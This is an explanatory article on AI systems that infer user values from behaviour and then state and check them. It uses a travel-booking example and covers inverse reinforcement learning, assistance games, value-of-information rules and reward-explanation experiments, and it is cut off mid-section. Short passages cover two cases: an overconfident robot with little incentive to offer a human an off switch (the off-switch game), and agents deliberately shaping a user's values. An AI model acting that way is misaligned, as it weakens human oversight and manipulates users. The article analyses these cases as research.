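# Transparent value inference: AI systems that state and check the user values they infer

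## What it means for an AI system to state the values it infers

In transparent value inference, an AI system infers what a person cares about from her behaviour, tells her what it inferred, and lets her confirm or correct it. Suppose a user of a travel-booking program books the cheapest available flight three times, and the program infers that price matters more to her than comfort. It could silently sort all her later searches by fare, which would push the roomier seats to the second page. Or it could ask her, "You seem to care more about price than comfort. Is that right?" Even if she says yes, it is still unclear whether her answer shows that the inference is right, and how many such questions she can answer before they take more effort than they save.

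### From a booking to an action

The program observes, infers, states, checks and acts, in that order. An error can occur at any of these five steps, and the later steps do not always catch it.

The program observes three purchases and, if its designers kept the logs, the flights she passed over, but not her reasons. Her employer may cap fares, or two of the tickets may have been for her son. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) want systems to start from behaviour, because people often give incomplete and hypothetical answers to questionnaires about their values. But they also count the reasons people give as behaviour, since a motive is often hard to infer from an action alone. A single message from the traveller ("my office won't refund more than £80") would undo the inference.

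The next step produces an inferred value: the system's conclusion about what a person values, drawn from behaviour or conversation and not from a direct statement. In machine learning this often takes the form of a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. A simple one lists the features of a flight, gives each a weight and adds them up:

score = −(w₁ × price) + (w₂ × legroom) − (w₃ × stops)

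The program searches for weights under which the flights she booked score higher than those she passed over. A large w₁ and a small w₂ represent "price matters more than comfort", but many other sets of weights will fit her three bookings equally well.

Liscio and colleagues sort the possible errors using the example of Amber, an invented citizen who joins an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. Software estimates her values, and the estimate is far from the group's. The software's list of values may lack something Amber cares about, or the list may be fine and the software may have inferred the wrong values from what she did. If Amber disputes that she differs from the group at all, the fault may lie in how the software combined everyone's values. A value could also be missing from the list in the traveller's case. She takes dawn flights, which happen to be cheap, to get a full day with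 her mother, but the program's list contains only price, comfort and speed.

The program can also misjudge what she thought her options were. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) illustrates this with a grid world, a board on which a person walks to one of several goals. Some goals are out of reach for anyone who ignores certain notches on the board. An observer who assumes the walker takes the notches into account will conclude that she likes her chosen goal best, when she may not have seen a way to reach one she likes more. The paper's proposed remedy is to infer the reward and the person's picture of the board together. If the traveller never noticed the filter for extra legroom, her bookings are much weaker evidence of how she values legroom than the program assumes.

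The program then has to put its conclusion into a form the traveller can read. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe two types of explanation. A system can list all the features and their weights, list only the most important ones, or group them under broader headings, such as "comfort" for legroom, noise and stops. Or it can show what the weights lead to, such as the flight it would pick next and the one it would rank last. A complete list may be more than a person can reason over at once. Sanneman and Shah also warn that even someone who understands every weight may not be able to work out the resulting plan. For example, the traveller could agree to "price over comfort" without realizing that it could mean spending nine hours overnight in a departure hall.

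"You are a thrifty person" goes much further beyond the record than "you chose the cheapest of the flights shown, three times." An evidence link, a pointer from the inferred value to the messages or actions behind it, lets the user see how much the program has generalized. If she can open the three bookings, she may notice that two of them were her son's.

In a check, the system shows the user an inferred value and invites her to confirm or correct it before the system acts on it. A correction can revise the value or reject it. The risk is false acceptance, in which the user confirms an inferred value that is wrong. She may click "yes" because she is in a hurry or because it is the quickest way to dismiss the prompt. She may also not know whether the value is right. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, holds that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people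 become aware of them mainly when an action sets two cherished values against each other. Liscio and colleagues add that some people will deliberately misreport their values.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, is a further reason for doubt. The traveller may defer to the statement on her screen because the program has kept better records of her bookings than she has, even though what she cares about is for her to judge. Such deference would increase the number of confirmations without making the inferences more accurate.

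Adding more checks does not solve that problem, because a system can over-ask, meaning it checks so often that the burden on the user, or the loss of her attention, outweighs the benefit. A traveller who is asked about her values at every search will soon stop reading the questions.

A system can act badly even on a value that it inferred correctly and the user sincerely confirmed. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order in a pandemic. Similarly, the traveller may put price first on every trip except one to a funeral. The program may also apply her preference for low prices to things it never asked about, and drop her travel insurance to save £11.

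### Values, preferences, intentions and facts

A stored fact is a detail the traveller can look up to check, such as her home airport or frequent-flyer number. An intention is what she is trying to do now, such as reach Lisbon by Friday, and it lapses when she gets there or gives up. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as the £62 flight with a stop above the £90 direct one, and it may or may not reflect a value. A value is something she considers important across many situations.

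*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". By that definition, the three bookings establish at most a preference, because they are all flights. To infer a value, the program must assume that she would choose hotels, shoes and a kitchen table the same way she chose flights. That assumption makes an inferred value useful, since it lets the program act sensibly in cases it has never seen. It also means that a mistake about a value affects more decisions than a mistake about one seat.

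Writers on AI do not always keep these terms apart. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, complain that definitions of value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, are diverse and often shallow, and that some authors give none. They place Sanneman and Shah among those who treat the problem as one of coordinating objective functions, or getting the machine's scores to match the person's. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* explicitly uses rewards as a proxy for values. This is convenient for a robot or a booking program, but a weight on price doesn't show whether the traveller is saving for a house, dislikes waste or is broke. Liscio and colleagues use "value preferences" to mean how a person ranks her values against one another, which is different from how she ranks flights.

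### The Schwartz values

Researchers who want to compare an inferred value with something outside the system often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's classification of basic human values. The original version arranges ten values in a circle, where neighbours share a motive and opposites conflict. Pursuing novelty, for example, tends to get in the way of keeping to tradition. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, where any division into named parts is somewhat arbitrary, and in 2012 they divided it into 19 narrower values. The original "security" covered both a person's own safety and the stability of society, so a system that displays "you value security" could be referring to either.

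The refined values fall into four groups, listed here as in *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence (caring), benevolence (dependability), universalism (concern), universalism (nature), universalism (tolerance) |
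| Self-enhancement | achievement, power (dominance), power (resources), face |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, tradition, humility |

The matching questionnaire, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, has 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* gives the endpoints of the scale as "not like me at all" and "like me very much".

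Neither price nor comfort appears among the 19 values. Comfort is fairly close to hedonism, which Schwartz and colleagues define by pleasure. Price could belong under power over resources, under personal security, or under none of the values. Liscio and colleagues report that such universal lists are commonly criticized as too generic for practical use, and they point to work on values defined for a particular context. A travel company would probably want a context-specific list, though the universal list has the advantage of an existing questionnaire.

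### Three policies

A system that has inferred a user's value can follow one of three policies. The first, silent inference, is to act on the value without telling the user. The second is to state the inference and proceed unless the user stops it. For example, the system sorts the results by fare under a line reading "Cheapest first, because you usually choose the cheapest. Change this." The third and most cautious policy is to wait for the user to confirm the inference before sorting the results.

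The two open policies differ in how the system treats a traveller's silence. If the system proceeds unless stopped, it counts a traveller who never read the line as having agreed to it. If it waits for her confirmation, it doesn't assume she agreed, but she gets no help in the meantime. A designer who looks only at how seldom users object could easily mistake unread notices for confirmations.

The classic treatment of the choice between acting and asking is that of Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which appeared in 1999. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, worked with LookOut, a program that scanned an email as the user opened it and estimated the probability p that she would want to schedule a meeting. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is for her. The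 expected utility of acting is then

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

and doing nothing and asking have formulas of the same shape. Each formula draws a straight line as p runs from 0 to 1, and the software picks whichever line is highest at the current p. Asking is typically less annoying than an unwanted action and less handy than a wanted one, so its line tends to be highest in the middle.

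Suppose, with made-up numbers, that acting is worth 1 if she wants the action and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if she wants it and 1 if she doesn't, and asking is worth 0.8 if she wants it and 0.7 if she doesn't. Then the best choice is to do nothing when p is below about 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.78, and act when it is higher. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If she is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more damage, so the software should need more confidence before it acts.

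When Horvitz's LookOut system chose to act, it filled in an appointment and displayed its guesses for the user to edit and save, which comes close to stating an inference and proceeding on it. When it asked first and got no reply, it waited for a time that depended on p, the inferred probability that the user wanted its help, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, treating silence as a no.

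This scheme only partly carries over to values. LookOut inferred an intention, and the user's next actions soon showed whether it was right. If she opened her calendar within a set time, the software recorded the message as relevant and learned from it. No comparable event shows whether the traveller values price over comfort. She may keep buying whatever the program lists first, and the program will count each purchase as support for its inference.

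### Confirming a value and approving an action

An AI system can ask a user "Book this flight for £74?" and "Does price matter more to you than comfort?" in the same box with the same two buttons, but the answers permit different things. If she says yes to the flight, she permits one purchase, whose price and departure time she can see, and does not reveal her reason. If she says yes to the value, she permits an open-ended series of later actions that she has not seen. Neither answer implies the other. She might approve the £74 flight because it lands near her sister's house, or agree that price comes first and still refuse the flight because it would mean a night in the departure hall.

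Liscio and colleagues borrow a broader notion of consent from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, which asks whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether she permitted it. An assistant that gets approval for every purchase could still fail this test every time if the user approves out of habit. Liscio and colleagues also want explicit channels for disputing what a system has inferred. The traveller, for example, could use one to strike out "price over comfort" months after she confirmed it.

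### Where the idea comes from

The idea of letting people inspect what software has concluded about them predates today's conversational systems. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) described tools for building user models, the explicit records a system keeps of a person's knowledge, beliefs and preferences. Its uses included a film adviser and a set of coaches for a text editor. The toolkit also included viewers that let users help ensure their own models were correct.

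Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, named the principle scrutability and illustrated it with Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wonders why it chose these stories for her. Jane should be able to find the part of her user model responsible for the choice and trace it to its sources, such as the high ratings she once gave to films about animals. Kay stored the model with those sources attached, and evidence links derive from that design. Kay's main argument for scrutability was that users should be able to feel in control. She also cited the European data protection directive of 1995, which let people demand their data in "intelligible form" along with any available information about its source.

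Horvitz's contribution was to account for the burden of interrupting the user. Kay's scheme could largely ignore this because Jane looked at her model when she chose to. In slides for a spring 2026 university course, Mutlu still presents Horvitz's paper as the foundational framework for systems that act unprompted.

Robotics researchers approached the problem through teaching. In the usual set-up, only the person knows the true reward function, and the robot infers it from her actions. Ideally she would choose the actions that teach it best, but Sanneman and Shah pointed out in 2021 that this requires her to keep track of what the robot has inferred so far, which may take more memory and patience than anyone has. They proposed that the robot tell her what it has inferred. Sanneman and Shah (2023) named the approach in *Transparent Value Alignment*, and Sanneman's (2023) doctoral thesis of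 the same title describes it as a two-way process of communication and inference. This work led to experiments with robots.

Liscio and colleagues presented their research agenda in the same year, at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS. It divides value inference into identifying which values matter in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings of a group. They argue that software cannot do this alone because people are often unaware of their own values. Software should therefore help people reflect, preferably by asking about a particular choice ("why did you take the 6 a.m. flight?") rather than what matters in life generally.

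A question that helps someone reflect may also change her mind. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, object that most alignment work still treats the person as a fixed source of information, although her expectations and values shift in response to what the machine does. They propose that agents model this influence and use it deliberately, for instance by slowing down to win back a user's trust. They concede that an agent could use the same means to influence someone for the worse. The traveller is a mild example. She may never have thought of herself as someone who puts price first until a program told her so, and she may then agree partly because she was told.

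## Why behaviour alone does not settle a person's values, and when asking pays

The standard model for inferring values from choices assumes that people usually, but not always, pick what suits them best. Each flight gets a utility U, which is its score under some set of weights w on price, legroom and stops. The probability that the traveller books flight i is then

P(i | w) = exp(β × U(i, w)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(β × U(j, w))

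where the sum covers every flight on her screen. The number β stands for how reliably she picks the best one. If two flights differ in utility by 1, she books the better one half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 4.

Bayes' rule runs the model backwards, from bookings to weights:

P(w | bookings) ∝ P(w) × P(booking 1 | w) × P(booking 2 | w) × P(booking 3 | w)

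Here P(w) is the probability the program gave to the weights w before it saw anything. Weights that made her bookings likely become more probable, and the rest become less probable. The program also has to assume a value for β. In simulations for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot did best with a middling value. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many different weights that predict the same best choice.

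*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small language models reason this way about flights. Each simulated user had fixed weights on price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. Before further training, Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, agreed with an ideal Bayesian reasoner about as often as chance. Training on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69%, and training on the Bayesian reasoner's own guesses, including its wrong ones, raised it to 84%. But these users always took the flight that scored highest under their weights, and their choices were not influenced by an employer or by what a website showed them first.

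### Three explanations for the same bookings

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the program considers four explanations for the traveller's three cheap bookings. She may be thrifty, her employer may cap fares, or she may take whatever is at the top of a list that happens to start with the cheapest flight. In each of these cases, she would book the cheapest flight 88% of the time. If she instead prefers comfort and chooses freely, she would book it 27% of the time.

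| Explanation | Belief before | Probability of all three bookings | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She cares most about price | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Her employer caps fares | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| She takes the first flight listed | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| She cares most about comfort and chose freely | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The bookings nearly rule out the last explanation but do not distinguish between the other three. A thousand more bookings under the same cap and sort order would leave the probability of thrift at 0.44. A program that did not account for employers or sort orders would do worse, because it would consider only thrift and comfort and give thrift a probability of 99%.

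Something she says, such as her remark about the refund limit, could break the tie. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, by Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), applies the same kind of update to what users say when they request a flight, so an agent can later book from options it has not seen.

### Many reward functions fit one record

The tie between thrift and the fare cap is an example of a general result in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero for everything, under which all choices are equally good. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function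 under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects a single reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

The noisy-choice model rules out the zero reward, since someone who cared about nothing would book at random. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much of the reward function is still undetermined. If a person can be in any of n situations and has k actions in each, her reward function consists of n × k numbers. Her behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities of her actions in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each situation, and any values for them will fit her behaviour.

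Behaviour alone does not settle a person's values because a choice depends on both what she gets now and what she expects it to lead to. A traveller may keep booking one airline because she likes its seats, or because she is close to earning a free flight. Even an observer who knows exactly how often she books it can't tell how much each reason matters to her. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that this limit holds however rich the data is, as long as the environment stays the same.

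However, Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer sees the same reward function at work in two sufficiently different environments, or in people who discount the future at two different rates, the reward is fixed up to a constant. The constant doesn't matter because adding it to every option changes no choice. If the airline scraps its points scheme and the traveller keeps booking that airline, she probably likes the seats. By the same logic, the program could learn more from one holiday that she pays for herself and chooses from a list sorted by departure time than from a hundred work trips.

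The choice of second environment matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same features but different layouts. Lessons in the first layout left an ambiguity that could cause mistakes in the second, while lessons in the second produced a reward function that worked in both. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a proof that sufficiently varied environments can guarantee good behaviour in a new one even when the reward function remains partly unknown.

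These proofs assume that the person wants the same thing in every environment. If a traveller is frugal with her own money but careless with her employer's, the two sets of bookings would not combine into one reward function. Cao and colleagues also warn that when two environments differ only slightly, small errors in estimating behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Values and irrationality

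So far β has been the only allowance for human error, and it treats mistakes as random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They model the person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

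Any reward function can explain any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. A traveller who books cheap flights may want low fares and be good at finding them. She may hate low fares and always choose the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and book cheap flights anyway. All three explanations fit her bookings perfectly.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third accounts, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann show this for simplicity measured as the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the wants and the competence takes only a few extra instructions, so "wants low fares, competent" and "hates low fares, perverse" are about equally simple. The account in which she wants nothing is among the simplest of all. An account that most people would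 find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. More observation wouldn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her behaviour perfectly.

Normative assumptions do help. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for beliefs about what people tend to want or how they tend to err, which observation alone can't supply. Everyone who watches the traveller makes such assumptions without noticing, which is why nobody takes the perverse reading seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" in their result and hope that a few modest assumptions, combined with enough data, will suffice.

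In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) assumed that people may hold false beliefs and may overweight immediate rewards, and inferred these failings together with the preferences. They note that a few actions often fit more than one set of preferences. A bias can even help the observer infer values, if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with rewards beyond it. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference, while an optimist takes the risk and shows it by heading for the reward she likes better.

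A system that asks people about their values still has to make an assumption, because a "yes" is also behaviour. It must assume that people confirm true statements about their values more readily than false ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values shift with details as slight as the order of the questions. This assumption is still much better to rely on than a guess about why somebody booked a flight, because researchers can check it. They can show people a statement that the researchers know is false and count how many accept it.

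### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty from the perspective of psychology. *The Inversion Problem* imagines a smart pantry that learns its owner's tastes from what she eats. She can't resist Doritos, so she used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects how quickly she finishes them and orders large ones. It predicts her eating very well but makes her life worse, because she wanted to eat fewer. They call this an inversion problem because the designer wants to know a person's mental state but has only their behaviour, and needs a theory of how mental states produce behaviour in order to work backwards. "More data alone are not a solution", they write, since more data improves predictions of what she will eat, not of what she wants. A companion comment by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), *Human bias in algorithm design*,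 makes the same criticism of algorithms that learn from biased choices.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best real case is an audit of Facebook. The Feed algorithm ranked posts by friends of the user's own race or, in India, religion above posts by other friends, although users said in a survey that they valued both about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, because people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends with some thought. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias, which supports their explanation.

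They are fairly optimistic about partial remedies. Search engine designers learned from eye-tracking studies that people click on high-ranked results partly because of their position, and improved their rankings by correcting for this. A travel site could likewise correct for its default sort order by giving less weight to the traveller's habit of booking the first flight listed. Designers can also compare several kinds of behaviour, because some take more thought than others. Reading every fare condition before booking is better evidence of what she values than a quick click.

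Another remedy is to ask a small sample of users what they really want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and apply the pattern to everyone else. This would spare most users the questions. But the program would then infer the traveller's values partly from the answers of people who resemble her, and she could not correct the inference unless the program told her about it.

### Why uncertainty gives a machine reason to ask

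*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the human and the robot as partners in a game, now usually called an assistance game, instead of having the robot only observe. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot therefore gains by finding out, and the human gains by teaching it. Asking a question is an ordinary move in this game, so the designer doesn't have to add a special rule for it.

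The paper's office-supplies example shows how teaching changes behaviour. A woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she wants staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A program that assumes she considers only the value of her own two items would therefore misread her choice. Similarly, a traveller who knows that a program is learning from her purchases might buy one expensive ticket just to teach it a preference.

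*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same researchers, examines the choice between acting and asking. A robot has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for her to allow or stop it. If she allows exactly the plans that are good for her, announcing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

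That result depends on her answer being informative. If she says yes at random, whatever the plan, asking can never do better than the better of the two alternatives, acting and switching off. The paper's example is a self-driving car that has no good reason to offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reaches the same conclusion about a robot that is very sure what the human wants and knows she is irrational. A travel program that was overconfident about its users' thrift, and treated them as careless, would have little incentive to ask them anything.

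*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on assistance games, notes that the robot's interpretation of any single action depends on the person's entire policy, meaning what she would have done in every other case. So when a system asks her to confirm a value it has inferred, her "yes" is informative only to the extent that she would have said "no" to a false inference.

### The value of a question

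Decision theorists have a rule for when to ask, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

value of asking = Σ P(answer) × (best expected value given that answer) − (best expected value now)

The system should ask a question if the expected benefit of knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. If the program would show the same flights whether or not the traveller is thrifty, asking about thrift has no benefit, however unsure the program is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds this rule into a test of AI agents. A solver calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if a fact stays unknown, and the test includes control facts that make no difference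 to the plan.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash applied the rule using their own probability estimates, including estimates of how a user would probably answer. One task was to predict a user's next flight from five earlier choices, with the option of asking first. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions. It fell short when the penalty for asking was high. In a guessing game with Gemini, at the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. A correct calculation shouldn't do worse on average than never asking, so the model was probably overestimating how much its questions would help.

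### What a "yes" is worth

The rule is more useful here if it allows for users who confirm things that aren't true. Suppose, for illustration, that a program believes with probability 0.7 that the traveller cares more about price than comfort. Acting on the inference gains 10 if it is right and loses 30 if it is wrong, because a night in a departure hall harms the traveller more than a cheaper fare helps. Acting without checking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. So if the program can't check, it should do nothing unless its probability rises above 0.75.

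If users always answered correctly, a check would be worth 7, because the program would act in the 70% of cases where its inference is right and do nothing in the rest. If users instead confirm a true inference 95% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, the program gets a "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. After a "yes", the probability that the inference is true is 0.665 ÷ 0.695, or 0.957. The program acts on a "yes" and does nothing on a "no", so the check is worth 0.665 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 5.75. In the next case, users confirm false inferences 60% of the time and everything else stays the same.

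| False inferences confirmed | Chance of a "yes" | Belief after a "yes" | Value of asking | Value after a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.695 | 0.957 | 5.75 | 3.75 |
| 60% | 0.845 | 0.787 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

With a penalty of 2 per question, asking is worthwhile only in the first case. Asking breaks even at a false-acceptance rate of about 52%. Above about 74%, a "yes" no longer raises belief above 0.75, so the question has no value even without the penalty.

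In the table, when false acceptance rises from 10% to 60%, the share of users who say yes rises from about 70% to about 85%. A designer who judged the program by its confirmation rate would wrongly think it had improved. If the program still assumed a false acceptance rate of 10%, it would be 96% confident after a yes when it should be 79% confident.

The value of a check depends on which answers are wrong, as well as how many. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove that asking beats every silent rule when the cost of a question plus the error rate of the answers is lower than the error rate without asking. Their proof assumes that a user is as likely to reject a true statement as to accept a false one. In the 60% case above, 21.5% of all answers are wrong. If that rate applied equally to true and false inferences, a check would be worth 3.56, and asking would still be worthwhile.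 It is worth only 1.25 because users mostly err by accepting false inferences, and acting on those does the damage.

### How frequent questions spoil one another

Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, which they describe as a first approximation. A fixed penalty accounts for the traveller's time, but not for the effect of frequent questions on her later answers.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the program has many separate inferences to check, all with the numbers above. With one check a week, she accepts 10% of false inferences, and each additional weekly check raises that rate by 5 percentage points for all the checks. At five checks a week, she accepts 30% of false inferences, and each check has a net value of 1.95, for a weekly total of 9.75. A sixth check lowers the total to 9.00, because it adds 1.50 but reduces the value of each of the other five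 by 0.45. The total falls to 1.35 at nine checks and −3 at ten.

A program that applied the value-of-information rule to one question at a time would go on to the ninth, because each question would still be worth asking on its own. To stop at five, it would have to count against each question the attention it takes from the others. The 5 points here are invented, and experiments would be needed to find out how fast attention really declines. If attention recovered fully between questions, the program could ask every question that was worth asking on its own. If attention declined faster than assumed here, the right number could be one or two a week, and the program would do best to use them on inferences where a mistake would be serious and the traveller is likely to notice that the statement is wrong.

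## Experiments with robots that explain what they have learned

A real traveller's rate of false acceptance is hard to measure because nobody can check her answer directly against what she values. Robotics researchers avoid this by writing the true reward function themselves. They give it to a simulated person, or to a participant who agrees to play by it, and keep it from the robot. If that person approves what the robot has learned, the researchers can tell whether the approval was a mistake. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and many used small game boards.

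### What each kind of explanation shows

A robot can list its weights, such as 0.7 for price, 0.2 for legroom and 0.1 for stops. A reader can then spot a weight that looks wrong, or notice that departure time is missing. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a broad range of explanation techniques in experiments with people, using reward functions with different numbers of features. Direct information about the reward worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving people all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Grouping features under broader headings was the next best technique for understanding, and was associated with a lower workload when rewards were complex.

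A heading can hide a mistake, though. A program that displays "comfort: 0.3" may put all of that weight on quiet cabins and none on legroom. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treated the loss of detail as something to measure. Their software groups features automatically by maximizing

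I(Y; Z) − λ × I(X; Z)

where X stands for the features, Z for the groups that the person sees, and Y for the reward. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits of information about the reward that survive the grouping. I(X; Z) is the number of bits about the features that the groups retain, and a larger λ penalizes that detail more, which gives broader groups.

Participants saw such groupings in two tasks, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. In both tasks, they reported a higher workload when the explanations were more complex, and they understood the reward's features less well when the groupings distorted the reward more. With more distortion, they also understood the robot's behaviour less well in the grid task, but not in the colour task, where the explanations were harder to draw clearly.

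Knowing a robot's weights is partly separate from knowing what it will do. In her thesis, Sanneman tested four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's. A factor analysis of the results found two components, which she calls feature alignment (agreement about features and weights) and policy alignment (agreement about behaviour).

Showing users examples of a program's behaviour helps with policy alignment. If the program shows a traveller the next flight it would book, she can object to an overnight wait without understanding the weights. But she can judge only the trips she is shown, and many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the program may book a sensible flight even if it has inferred her preferences wrongly.

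Showing several kinds of information together doesn't reliably help people predict what an agent will do. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested explanations of a game-playing agent on 124 participants. Some saw a saliency map, some saw bars representing rewards, and some saw both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choice. Only the combination significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, and it took disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, the people who saw both were worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action.

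A robot can also contrast what it did with something else it could have done. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) gives the example of a car that earns 4 points for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving. A viewer can guess that the reward function penalizes swerving or closeness to the other lane, but she can't tell which from a single comparison.

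Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a reward function learned from 1,000 demonstrations of a rescue in a burning building. In place of a human viewer, they trained a neural network on 800 contrasting pairs, described by 46 hand-picked features, and had it predict the rewards of new pairs. Its predictions correlated with the true outputs at 0.60 at best, so it missed much of the reward function. It learned most from pairs with a large difference in reward. Using short pairs made little difference, but the researchers caution that it may matter for people, who can compare only a few features at once.

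People don't seem to have a general preference for contrastive explanations. In a user study, *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared contrastive descriptions of an agent's behaviour with complete ones. Participants generally preferred the complete description on at least one measure when it was as short as the contrastive one or shorter. When the contrastive description was much shorter, there was no significant difference.

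A robot's questions can also show what it has learned. Suppose the program asks the traveller to choose between a dawn flight and a midday flight, both cheap. She can infer that it is confident about her price preference but unsure when she wants to fly. If one flight cost £300, she might conclude that it had learned nothing about price. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey have studied robots that choose questions to reveal what they have learned. But an overconfident robot has little reason to ask about what it has got wrong, so its questions may never reveal the mistake.

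### Passing or failing an explanation

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, turned explanations into a test that the robot has to pass. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns from recorded trips. The recorded driver always stops for people walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. The car might learn any of four rules that fit the recordings: stop for people, with or without dogs; stop only for people with dogs; stop for people or dogs; or stop for any object, including a plastic bag. The intended rule is to stop for people or dogs, and a car that learned to stop only for people with dogs might hit a stray dog.

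The procedure starts with pairs of recorded trips, with one trip in each pair ranked above the other. The car uses these pairs to compute how probable each reward function is, and adopts the most probable one. A tester then picks a situation from the recordings, such as a woman crossing with two dogs, and asks the car to explain the reward it assigns to that situation. The car reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.

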